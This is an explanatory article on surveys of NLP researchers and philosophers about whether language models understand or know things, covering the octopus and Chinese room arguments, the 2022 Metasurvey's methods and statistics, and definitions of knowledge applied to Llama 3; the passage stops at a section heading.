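# Surveys of AI researchers and philosophers on whether language models understand

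## Background: the dispute about machine understanding and how experts came to be polled on it

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study and development of programs that handle human language, whether a program trained only on text could understand language. Of those polled, 51% said it could and 49% said it could not. The poll, published as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, is the best known of several surveys since 2020 of AI researchers, philosophers and sometimes the public on whether machines understand, know things, are intelligent or have experiences.

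Language models are programs that learn to predict text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. This process covers an enormous body of writing. A text-only model learns from written text alone, while a multimodal model also learns from images, sensor readings or other data. The NLP researchers were judging the claim that some text-only model, given enough data and computing power, could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". They could agree without believing that any existing model understood anything.

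### Form and meaning

The best-known argument that language models do not understand comes from two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, pixels or movements of the mouth and hands, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate by using it. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. A text-only model receives only *e*'s, so in their view it has nothing from which to learn the pairing, however much text it is trained on.

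They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the castaways. Small talk goes well, because the other castaway makes sense of the replies. When that castaway sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. Then a bear attacks, and the castaway begs for help making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with a stick, so it can't help.

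The story combines a point about definitions with a prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a thorough enough test. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible answers to such messages, so the prediction looks much weaker than it did in 2020. But it has not had a clean test. Cheng and Cotterell point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone, since developers also train them on people's judgments of their answers. Bender and Koller had allowed from the start that data beyond bare text might teach a system some meaning.

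The opposing view is that predicting text well enough requires a grasp of what the text is about. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that a model that is good at guessing the next token (a word or part of one) must have grasped the "underlying reality" that produced it. For example, no model can store the answer to every possible sum, so a model that reliably completes sums such as "4,817 + 2,356 =" must be doing something like addition. People who hold this view expect the same to be true of text about people, places and physical objects.

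High test scores don't necessarily show that a language model understands, because a model can score well by exploiting cues in the test. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which a program had to pick the statement that supports an argument. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, came close to human scores. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped give away the right answer, and when they rebuilt the test without those cues, BERT did little better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that larger models can exploit patterns too subtle for people to notice, which would make high scores hard for either side of the dispute to interpret.

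Another reply, *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), challenges the octopus example itself, objecting that an animal that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication. It grants that a language model cannot by itself carry out instructions in the physical world, but holds that such a model could in principle master language much as a person does. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the numerical representations of words that models learn from text can be mapped onto the representations that vision models learn from pictures, accurately enough to find the visual concept from the word. This is a problem for anyone who thinks text carries no trace of the world. Bender and Koller's view is not quite that strong, since they accept that models capture which words are similar and count this as a weak reflection of meaning.

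Much of the dispute is over what "meaning" covers. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls Bender and Koller's argument convincing under only some mainstream definitions of meaning, and adds that the argument supports no strong prediction about multimodal models. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the disagreement through the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference (the thing it picks out) and its sense (the way it presents that thing). "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A text-only model lacks meaning if meaning requires reference, but arguably has some if sense counts as well.

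Cheng and Cotterell have since put part of the pessimists' case into mathematics. Let *M* be the meaning a speaker intends, *U* the utterance and *C* the context. The uncertainty about *M* that remains for someone who has only the utterance is

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who knows the context. The second is what the context adds once the listener has the words. When a builder shouts "Slab!", for example, a listener needs to know about the building site to understand that he wants someone to bring him a slab. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the total on the left limits how often any system, even a perfect learner with unlimited text, can recover the intended meaning from the utterance alone. The same limit applies to a human who sees only the word "Slab!", and the context *C* includes the earlier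 conversation, which a chatbot usually has. One can therefore accept the theorem and still think that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Their 51% figure therefore reflects respondents' views on what the word should mean as well as their views on machines.

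### Understanding, knowledge, intelligence and experience

Surveys of experts have asked about four different capacities, and a yes to one is not a yes to the others.

A person who hears "Open the window!" and grasps what the speaker wants has understood the sentence. Knowledge concerns facts, and someone who can say without guessing that Paris is the capital of France knows it. A crow that has never encountered a latch and works out how to lift it shows intelligence. A creature or system has subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that creature or system, as there is something it is like to have a toothache.

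Understanding is different from both knowledge and experience. A schoolchild may know that *E* = *mc*² without understanding it, and a dog can feel pain without understanding language. But some people think understanding can depend on experience. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which, on one view, can only be understood by linking it to a sensation that a system without a body has never had. Someone who holds that view may answer a question about understanding based on their beliefs about experience. The term "intelligence" is even less precise. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers what the term involves and offered both language understanding and consciousness as possible components.

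### Why researchers poll themselves

The NLP survey grew out of a dispute about machine understanding. Bender told Quanta Magazine, for its oral history of the field, that she had been having "unending arguments on Twitter" with people who insisted that language models understand. Koller suggested writing a peer-reviewed version to end the arguments, but the paper did not end them. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, responded with a paper-length blog post. In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 and far more capable, and the dispute became harder to avoid. Younger researchers recall feeling that they had to pick a side. By 2022 some in the field thought the discussion had deteriorated so badly that it needed repair, and the survey was one attempt to improve it.

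Michael was its first author, so he had already argued publicly against one of the positions the survey asked about. He and his co-authors also chose the questions by voting among themselves. This could have affected the wording of the questions, but it is no reason to distrust the count.

Their model was a survey of philosophers. In November 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers, working through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, asked philosophers at 99 leading departments for their views on 30 questions, which ranged from free will to the existence of God but did not include machines. They also ran a Metasurvey, in which philosophers estimated how their colleagues would answer. According to PhilPapers, 727 people took part in the Metasurvey.

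*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) explains why philosophers' guesses about their colleagues' views matter. Every field has "received wisdom", views that one may use as premises without defending them. Bourget and Chalmers think these are more likely to be the views that most members *believe* most members hold than the views most members actually hold. Suppose most philosophers were dualists, who think that the mind is something over and above the physical, but each thought the rest were physicalists, who deny this. Dualists would then have to argue at length for a position that most of their readers already shared. A philosopher might also weaken an article by leaving out a good argument solely because she wrongly thinks her colleagues reject its premise. In the Metasurvey, philosophers' estimates of what the profession believed were often far off.

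Michael and colleagues applied the same reasoning to NLP, where a young researcher might avoid a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it. Neither team presented its poll as a way to find out who is right. Bourget and Chalmers considered treating philosophers' opinions as evidence of philosophical truth, as biologists' opinions are evidence about evolution, but declined to rely on this idea, noting that philosophers arguably converge less over time than scientists do.

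PhilPapers ran a second survey in 2020, with 100 questions, a few of them about machines. The organisers dropped the Metasurvey that time because, according to a PhilPapers planning document, the first survey's results were by then too well known for the guesses to be interesting.

### How to read such a poll

A survey describes its target population, the people it is meant to be about, only as well as the people who answer resemble those who do not. Michael and colleagues defined theirs as anyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years. They counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 who completed the survey, 327 met the condition, and the published percentages cover only those 327, leaving out anyone who took no side on a question. (Mitchell and Krakauer, whose article is a common source for the 51%, wrongly give it as a share of all 480.)

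About 5% of the target population therefore responded. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers received replies from 931 of 1,972 philosophers, or 47%, and still warned in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* of possible selection bias. Self-selection occurs when people with a special interest in a subject are more likely to reply, and at a response rate of 5% the distortion could be large. If the NLP researchers who did not reply leaned 60 to 40 towards yes, the whole field would lean nearly 60 to 40 too, but the survey would still have reported an even split. Even a perfectly random sample of 327 would have a margin of error of about five points either way, so a result of 51% does not establish which side has the majority.

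For some surveys, the response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the invitations. Højer and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, Bluesky and LinkedIn. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, recruited through university email lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a site where people exchange survey responses.

The answer scale also affects the result. Michael and colleagues used a scale with no neutral midpoint. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, and were told to pick a side even if they leaned only slightly. They could also opt out, for instance by calling the question ill-posed. Such a scale counts "it depends, probably not" as a no. Loakman and Lin used a five-point scale with a midpoint, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those from a four-point scale. After each group of statements,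 Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict what share of the target population would agree. Those predictions measure what the field believes about its own opinions and are not further votes on the issue.

Dates matter because the models changed quickly. The NLP researchers answered in mid-2022, about five months before ChatGPT's release, when GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were the prominent models. By mid-2024, Guerzhoy was comparing the octopus to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024). Also in 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the American public about machine experience for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). None of the respondents in the main surveys had seen the models of 2026. The table lists these surveys by date of fieldwork.

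| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Concept asked about | Models then current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 PhilPapers Survey | October–November 2020 | 1,785 philosophers, just over 1,000 of whom answered the questions about machines | Understanding; consciousness | GPT-3 |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 327 NLP researchers | Understanding | GPT-3, PaLM |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 2024 | 582 AI researchers; 838 US adults | Subjective experience | GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 |
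| Højer and colleagues | November 2024–January 2025 | 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields | Intelligence | GPT-4, o1 |
| Loakman and Lin | 2025 | 76 AI practitioners; 212 members of the public | Thought and consciousness | ChatGPT in its 2025 versions |

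## NLP researchers on understanding: the 2022 Community Metasurvey

The 51% figure comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, which consisted mainly of 32 statements in six groups, on subjects from the influence of private companies to the carbon footprint of training large models. Only three of the statements were about understanding. The responses to the others show what else people tended to believe if they thought a machine could understand language.

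### Writing the questions

Michael and colleagues looked for issues that NLP researchers often discussed and publicly disagreed about, especially ones where people seemed to see themselves as a minority or to take their own view for granted. They brainstormed a long list, voted on it and kept roughly the top 30. Selecting for disagreement made divided answers more likely but did not guarantee them. For example, 88% agreed that the field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and 89% agreed that NLP research has on balance been good for the world.

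In February and March 2022, Michael tested drafts of the survey in six pilots with about 26 people from computer science and linguistics departments, mostly in the United States. Some pilot groups worked more on AI ethics and others more on machine learning, so both sides of the field could object to the wording. After filling in the draft, each group discussed on a video call which questions seemed leading, why they might refuse to answer some, and what might make them stop halfway. The team then revised the wording and instructions.

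The 2022 Community Metasurvey gives two reasons for not writing each statement in two opposite versions and showing each respondent one at random: this would complicate the analysis too much, and the people who would attack a claim are not always the same people who would defend its opposite. So every respondent read that a text-only model *could* understand language, and the survey could not detect any tendency to agree with whatever they read.

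The team used a scale without a midpoint, which pollsters call a forced choice, to make people work out which side they were on. They warn that the resulting percentages include many people without firm views. Respondents who could not pick a side could say they knew too little about the issue, call the question ill-posed, or decline to answer.

In the meta-questions, respondents predicted one another's answers by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The survey took about 20 minutes, and the team offered to donate $10 to charity for each respondent.

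### Who answered

The team defined the target population by publications in the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. This let the team compare respondents with the ACL's membership statistics, and it gave respondents a definite group to make guesses about.

Michael and colleagues advertised the survey by email to the ACL's members, on Twitter, in Slack channels and on the Chinese platform WeChat. They also sent personal invitations to some of the field's most prolific authors, and four of them handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. Of the respondents, 37% heard about the survey on Twitter, 21% through the ACL's email, 19% through other mailing lists and messaging channels, 15% by word of mouth and 3% through advertising at the conference.

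About three quarters of respondents used Twitter to keep up with the field. Bender and her opponents had been arguing about understanding there, so people who had watched that argument were probably overrepresented. It is hard to know which way this pushed the result, since the argument could have hardened views on either side. The team accepts that Twitter was probably a large source of bias, but replies that the survey was partly meant to improve the field's public debate, much of which took place there. That is a fair defence of the meta-questions but a weaker one of the 51% figure, which people usually quote as the opinion of NLP researchers in general.

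The sample also leaned towards the United States, home to 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, and Americans were more likely to think that a text-only model could understand. Pollsters often correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Michael and colleagues decided not to, because they had reliable figures only for ACL members, not for the target population, and because some groups were tiny. About 3% of respondents, roughly ten people, lived in China, compared with 9% of ACL members. Weighting would have tripled the influence of those ten, who may not have been typical of Chinese researchers.

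The 51% who thought that a text-only model could understand language are a share of the 327 respondents in the survey's target population, so they number at most 167. Mitchell and Krakauer treat the figure as a share of all 480 people who finished the survey, which would make the number about 245. This error makes the survey look almost 50% larger than it was. It also misstates who the result describes, because the 480 include people who had published little or nothing at the field's main venues. Højer and colleagues correctly cite 327 valid responses.

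### The three statements about understanding

The 51% figure is for the first statement, that some text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The second statement made the same claim about a multimodal model, such as one with "access to images, sensor and actuator data". Actuators are the motors and other parts that move a robot, so this covers models that learn from physical action as well as from pictures. The last statement was that researchers can, in principle, judge how well a model understands language from its scores on "text-only classification or language generation benchmarks".

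The table gives the results, along with the scaling statement discussed below.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| A multimodal model could understand language | 67% | 60% |
| Text-only benchmarks can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

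Agreeing with the text-only statement only requires thinking that at least one such model, given as much data and computing power as it needs, could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Disagreeing means ruling this out for every possible text-only model and every non-trivial sense of "understand", so it is more surprising that 49% disagreed than that 51% agreed.

Some respondents who disagreed may not have meant that no text-only model could ever understand language. Michael and colleagues point out that people probably answered quickly, and that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Some may have answered "Does GPT-3 understand language?", which was on many people's minds in 2022, instead of "Could any text-only model ever understand language?" They could have disagreed because of GPT-3's mistakes, without any view on what is possible in principle.

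The team's charts label the statement "LMs understand language" (LMs are language models), which makes it easy for readers to mistake it for a claim about existing systems. Respondents saw only the full statement, so anyone who reports that half of NLP researchers think language models understand language is repeating the label rather than what respondents were asked.

#### Text alone and text with other data

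A multimodal model can learn from all the text a text-only model uses, plus images or sensor data, so anyone who thinks text is enough for understanding should also accept the multimodal statement. If respondents were consistent, about half thought text could be enough. About a sixth thought text alone was not enough but that text combined with other kinds of data could be. The remaining third thought that even the added data would not produce understanding. These shares are approximate because the published totals do not show how each person combined their answers, and slightly different numbers of people opted out of each statement.

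Bender and Koller's argument supports the middle group's position, since they allow that data beyond text might supply some meaning. The third of respondents who rejected both statements need a further reason. They might think that understanding requires feelings, or that no amount of training on data gives a machine real concepts. Or they might not want the field to use the word "understand" for machines, which was a legitimate reason to answer no, because the instructions asked how the field should use the word. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a version of this last view, that talking about understanding in such systems is a category error.

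#### Learning from text and testing with text

Only 36% of respondents thought that text-only benchmarks could measure understanding, while 51% thought that a text-only model could have it. At least 15% or so must therefore have held the compatible views that a model could learn to understand from text and that text-only benchmarks could not measure how well it did.

Suppose one student learns chemistry from a textbook and another memorises the answers to past exam papers. The first student understands some chemistry and learned all of it from text. But if the exam repeats old questions, both may get the same mark, so the examiner cannot tell which of them understands.

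Researchers have good reason to worry that language models can pass tests of understanding without understanding. In the argument test on which BERT nearly matched people, one item argues that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The program must then choose whether grand theft auto is a felony or not. A person sees that the argument only makes sense if stealing the car was a felony, but a model that relies on cue words can answer correctly without that step. Mitchell and Krakauer add that researchers who gave their tests names such as "reading comprehension" and "general language understanding" were already assuming that a high score takes humanlike understanding.

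Someone who thinks that understanding can come from text but does not trust text-only benchmarks might want to examine the model's internals or test whether it can use language to complete tasks in the physical world.

The reverse combination also makes sense. In Bender and Koller's story, the octopus reveals its lack of understanding when it replies uselessly to the castaway's request for help against the bear. Both the request and the reply are text, so a reader persuaded by the story could conclude that text-only models do not understand and that a good enough test in text would show it. Each respondent who held this view raises the share who held the opposite combination further above 15%.

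The word "benchmarks" may also partly explain the low figure for testing. Since 88% of respondents thought the field focused too much on benchmark scores, some probably disagreed because they distrust benchmarks. They might have accepted another text-based test, such as a long, open-ended conversation.

#### Leaving "understand" undefined

Michael and colleagues did not define "understand" because any definition would have settled the question in advance for some respondents and seemed plainly wrong to others. Many respondents commented that the statements were harder to judge without a definition and that they would have preferred one. But only 3–5% (about 10 to 16 people) called any one of the three statements ill-posed.

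The instructions reserved that answer for people who rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, or who could find no coherent reading of the statement. Someone who saw several reasonable readings could choose one and answer. The low figure therefore suggests that nearly everyone found a reading they could respond to, though they may well have chosen different ones.

### What respondents expected of one another

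On average, respondents predicted that 49% would agree with the text-only statement, close to the actual 51%. Michael and colleagues conclude that the field knew it was divided, and they advise authors writing for a broad NLP audience not to take either position for granted.

The advice is sensible, but the average prediction is weaker evidence than it looks. The team averaged the guesses by treating each range as its midpoint, so a guess of 20–40% counted as 30%. If half the respondents had guessed 20–40% and the other half 60–80%, the average would have been exactly 50%, even though every guess was wrong. Individual guesses were often poor. When Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by their confidence in their predictions, each group missed by about 20 percentage points on average across the whole survey. The "completely confident" group had the largest average error, though most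 differences between groups were too small to mean much.

A person who doesn't know what colleagues think will probably guess something near 50%. The average predictions show this pull towards the middle, ranging only from 35% to 73% across the 32 statements, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. When actual agreement is 51%, people who know that the field is split and people who are just guessing give the same answer. Researchers had been arguing about the question in public for two years, which is better evidence that they knew about the split.

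Respondents' largest error in predicting each other's views was about scaling, which here means making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. They guessed that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of established techniques, with resources that could exist this century, will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed. They also guessed that 53% would want NLP researchers to draw more on fields such as linguistics and cognitive science, but 82% did.

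Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of very large models such as PaLM had made enthusiasm for scaling seem more common than it was. They included the meta-questions to detect this kind of mistake.

Comparing the 51% with the scaling result shows that at least a third of respondents must have thought a text-only model could understand language while doubting that scaling up existing techniques would solve the field's problems. These views are compatible, because a model that understands language might need a design nobody has thought of yet, and because understanding language in some non-trivial sense requires much less than solving every important problem in NLP.

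The "surprisingly popular" rule uses such predictions to choose an answer. It picks whichever answer gets more votes than people expected. Suppose a crowd votes on whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Many wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The few who know the capital is Canberra say no, but expect to be outvoted. "No" therefore gets more votes than the crowd predicted, and the rule correctly selects it, even if "yes" wins the vote.

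Applied to the Metasurvey, the rule would favour the view that multimodal models could understand language (67% agreed, against a predicted 60%) and reject the view that text-only benchmarks can measure understanding. The two-point difference on text-only models is too small to favour either answer. Michael and colleagues mention the rule but rightly do not treat its answers as the truth. The rule works when an informed minority knows a fact that the others do not, as with Canberra, and it is not clear that anyone has such knowledge about machine understanding.

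### Optimists, pessimists and mixed views

People's answers about understanding correlated with some of their other opinions. The team measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks respondents from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement on each of two statements and compares the rankings. The result ranges from −1 to +1, where +1 means the rankings are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means neither helps predict the other. The team placed respondents who opted out in the middle of the ranking, and leaving them out made almost no difference.

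People who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to think recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI (+0.42). AGI usually means AI that can do most of what people can do, but the team did not define this term either. The same people were less likely to think that solving some important problems in NLP will require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar (−0.38), or that the field focuses too much on scale (−0.35). They were also somewhat more likely to accept the strong claim about scaling (+0.30).

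Michael and colleagues describe these as two outlooks, "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist". Optimists expect large models to achieve a lot, perhaps even AGI. Pessimists think the field has focused too much on model size and should learn more from linguistics and cognitive science.

These views can support one another. If a text-only model can come to understand language just by learning to predict it, there is less need to build grammar in by hand, and making models larger looks like a better use of money. But the link might also come partly from loyalty to a camp. The team suggests reading the answers as something between sincere belief and a signal of where a person stands. For example, a pessimist might reject the text-only statement partly because they associate it with optimists.

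Even so, the correlations are only moderate. If every answer were a plain yes or no and both statements divided people evenly, a correlation of +0.42 would mean that 71% of people gave the same answer to both statements and 29% gave different answers.

The totals also show that many people held mixed views. While 51% thought that a text-only model could understand language, 72% thought that the field focuses too much on scale. Opt-outs aside, at least 23% of respondents must have held both views, combining the optimists' position on understanding with the pessimists' position on scale. That is at least two fifths of those who agreed with the text-only statement. Another correlation fits neither outlook, and the team does not explain it. People who thought that multimodal models could understand language were more likely to think that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value (+0.38).

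A second analysis examined all the answers at once, using principal component analysis. This method finds the combination of answers on which respondents differ most, then the next such combination, and so on. Each combination, or component, accounts for some share of all the differences between respondents. If the field were split into two camps, so that one answer predicted all the others, the first component would account for nearly all the differences.

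In the Metasurvey, the first principal component accounted for 11.7% of the variance. The next three accounted for 5.5%, 5.2% and 4.0%, and it took 34 components to reach 80%. The 11.7% slightly understates how closely opinions were related, because the analysis also included facts about respondents, such as their country and job, which two camps of opinion would not fully explain. But it is still far lower than we would expect if respondents formed two camps, and Michael and colleagues say that individuals do not divide cleanly into optimists and pessimists.

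The first component shows that understanding was close to the centre of the field's disagreements. The answer about text-only models has the most weight in it, followed by the answer about multimodal models. The next three are the views that the carbon footprint of training is not a major concern, that the field does not focus too much on scale, and that linguistic structure is unnecessary. The team named this component "Scaling Maximalism", which is a little misleading because the strong claim about scaling is not among the five answers with the most weight.

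Other opinions predicted people's answers about understanding better than their country, gender or career stage did.

### How precise the 51% is

The margin of error of about five points comes from a standard formula. The margin is 1.96 times the standard error, which is wide enough to cover the true figure in 95 out of 100 random samples. For 51% of 327 people it is

1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 327) ≈ 0.054

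or 5.4 percentage points either way. The true figure could then easily lie anywhere between about 46% and 56%.

Two small corrections change the margin of error in opposite directions. Opt-outs reduce the number of answers, though always by less than a fifth, so the margin could be as large as about 6 points. The target population had only 6,323 members, and a sample of 327 gives slightly more precise estimates for a group of that size than for a very large one, which lowers the margin from 5.4 to about 5.3 points. With either correction, the range still includes 50%.

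A survey would need about 3,800 random answers, or some 60% of the target population, to establish reliably whether the 51% reflects a true majority. No survey of the field is likely to get that many, and one is probably not worth attempting, because the difference between 49% and 51% matters little. Neither view was rare, which is more important, and the Metasurvey supports this much better than it supports a majority for either side.

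The same calculation gives ranges of 62–72% for the multimodal statement and 31–41% for the statement about benchmarks, so chance alone is very unlikely to have put either result on the wrong side of 50%. But the calculation doesn't account for self-selection.

Michael and colleagues published the final version of their paper in July 2023, after GPT-4's release, and noted that opinions on the role of scale might have changed since respondents answered. No repeat of the survey seems to have appeared by December 2026. In June 2026, ACL (2026) invited members to fill in a short questionnaire before its president's annual address, but the invitation did not mention the 2022 statements.

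## Philosophers on understanding and knowledge: the Chinese room question and whether models know

NLP researchers split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language. On a related survey question a year and a half earlier, most philosophers thought that an imaginary room that converses in Chinese understands nothing. In 2024, a much smaller survey asked philosophers and computer scientists whether language models know anything.

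### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle imagines himself shut in a room while people outside pass him notes in Chinese under the door. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes, but he follows a computer program by hand to work out which ones to send back. His replies convince the people outside that there is a Chinese speaker in the room.

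Searle argues that a computer running the program does the same thing he does, so if following the rules does not make him understand Chinese, it does not make the computer understand it either. He concludes that programming a computer can make it appear to understand language but cannot make it really understand. If he is right, a computer could pass the Turing test, by conversing so well that people take it for a human, without understanding anything.

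The full question in the 2020 survey of philosophers was "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). The survey did not describe the room. Respondents could accept or lean towards an answer, endorse both, propose an alternative, call the question too unclear, say that there is no fact of the matter, or say they were undecided.

In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 67.12% of the 1,031 philosophers who answered the Chinese room question accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 17.85% accepted or leaned towards "understands", and 15.13% gave another answer. The percentages exclude another 122 who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough to answer.

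The survey required a sixth of its participants to answer this question and made it optional for the rest. The people who had to answer gave almost the same results, which suggests that the volunteers' views were not unusual. With so many respondents, the margin of error on the 67% is about three points either way. Self-selection into the survey is a bigger worry, since only 23% of the philosophers invited completed it.

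Philosophers of cognitive science were more likely than philosophers of mind to say that the Chinese room understands. The blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* lists the answers by field for a narrower group of leading departments. Among 91 philosophers of mind, 15% said the room understands and 70% said it does not, much like philosophers in general. Among 44 philosophers of cognitive science, 34% said it understands and 50% said it does not. The second group is small, so its 34% could easily be off by 14 points. But the difference fits their other views, since 78% of philosophers of cognitive science were physicalists, compared with 60% of philosophers of mind. Across the whole survey, dualists were less likely than others to think the room understands (a correlation of −0.35).

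### From the room to a language model

It might seem to follow that two thirds of philosophers think language models understand nothing. There are several reasons why it does not.

The question could be about either the man or the whole room. In the story, the man knows no Chinese, so hardly anyone thinks he understands it. The dispute is over whether the whole system, which includes the man, the rules and any notes he makes, understands Chinese. The best-known objection to Searle, the systems reply, holds that it does, much as a person can understand Chinese although none of her brain cells do. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

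A philosopher who accepts the systems reply but took the question to be about the man would have answered "doesn't understand", just as Searle would, and there is no way to tell how many did this. Most respondents probably had the whole system in mind, since the question names the room and the systems reply is well known. Only 6% called the question too unclear to answer.

The room also works differently from a language model. Searle's man follows explicit instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas a language model computes each word from billions of numbers set during training. One could think that a rulebook for matching shapes contains no understanding but that a trained model might have some, because learning to predict text may have forced it to represent what the text is about.

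A defender of Searle would reply that the man in the room could do the model's arithmetic by hand. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers and uses nearly all of them to produce each token. At one multiplication a second, the man would need about 5,500 years per token, but in principle he could do it without understanding any of the conversation. Anyone who accepts Searle's argument in this general form should therefore deny that language models understand. Critics think our intuitions about a man with a rulebook are a poor guide to a process on this scale.

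The survey did not ask about the general argument, and a philosopher can deny that this room understands without thinking that no program could. In the same survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, more than twice the share who thought the room understands. The room result is also compatible with the NLP survey's 51%, because someone can think that this room understands nothing but that some text-only model could understand language.

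### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked about language models directly, and about knowledge instead of understanding. They were responding to a loose use of "know" in NLP, where researchers often say that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ___". But a model may answer "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently, and it is not obvious whether such a model knows the capital.

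Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model.

- Knowledge is true belief. This is Crispin Sartwell's view. A lucky guess does not count, because a belief has to fit into a system of related beliefs and a guess does not. A model must be confident of the statement and of everything that follows from it, and must not be confident of anything that contradicts it.
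- Knowledge is justified true belief. Someone who has counted the oranges on a table knows that there are five. A model must be confident of a true statement and also have some justification for it, such as sound reasoning or a source in its training data. (Fierro and colleagues credit this definition to Robert Nozick, who actually defended a rival one. The idea goes back at least to Plato.)
- Knowledge is unanalysable. Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief plus other ingredients, and that belief is better explained as an attempt at knowledge. Fierro and colleagues translate this as having the statement in a "knowledge bank". On the most extreme reading, a model knows whatever it outputs.
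- Knowledge comes from intellectual virtue. For Linda Zagzebski, a person knows something when she reaches the truth because she was thinking well and aiming at the truth. Suppose a man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from him. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he was right by luck. A model must believe the statement purely because it aims at the truth, and Fierro and colleagues say that how to test for this is an open question.
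- Knowledge is what supports correct predictions. On this view, which they take from J. L. Austin, a person who knows something can use it to get related matters right. A model must be right about the statement and probably right about its relevant consequences, but occasional mistakes are allowed.

### Does Llama 3 know that platypuses are mammals?

To show that the choice of definition matters, Fierro and colleagues questioned a small version of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but it answered no when asked whether mammals lay eggs. These answers contradict one another, because if platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not, platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore fails the true-belief definition.

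Fierro and colleagues then asked the model to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals. It listed common mammal features such as fur and milk, noted that platypuses have them, and explained that platypuses belong to a group of mammals that lay eggs. The researchers checked the steps and concluded that the model has a justified true belief. It also passes the prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and so will rarely lead to a mistake.

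Oddly, the model has a *justified* true belief but not a true belief, because the two definitions use different notions of belief. The true-belief definition requires the model to accept every consequence of what it believes, while the justified-true-belief definition only requires confidence in the statement itself.

The stricter requirement is probably too strict. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning mammals in general. The requirement would also mean that anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic must believe every theorem that follows from them, which nobody does. It is also not clear that Llama 3 believed that no mammals lay eggs, since it mentioned some that do in its explanation. The example shows that the same model can count as knowing something under one definition but not another, but it is weak evidence that this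 model lacked knowledge in any ordinary sense.

### What the two groups answered

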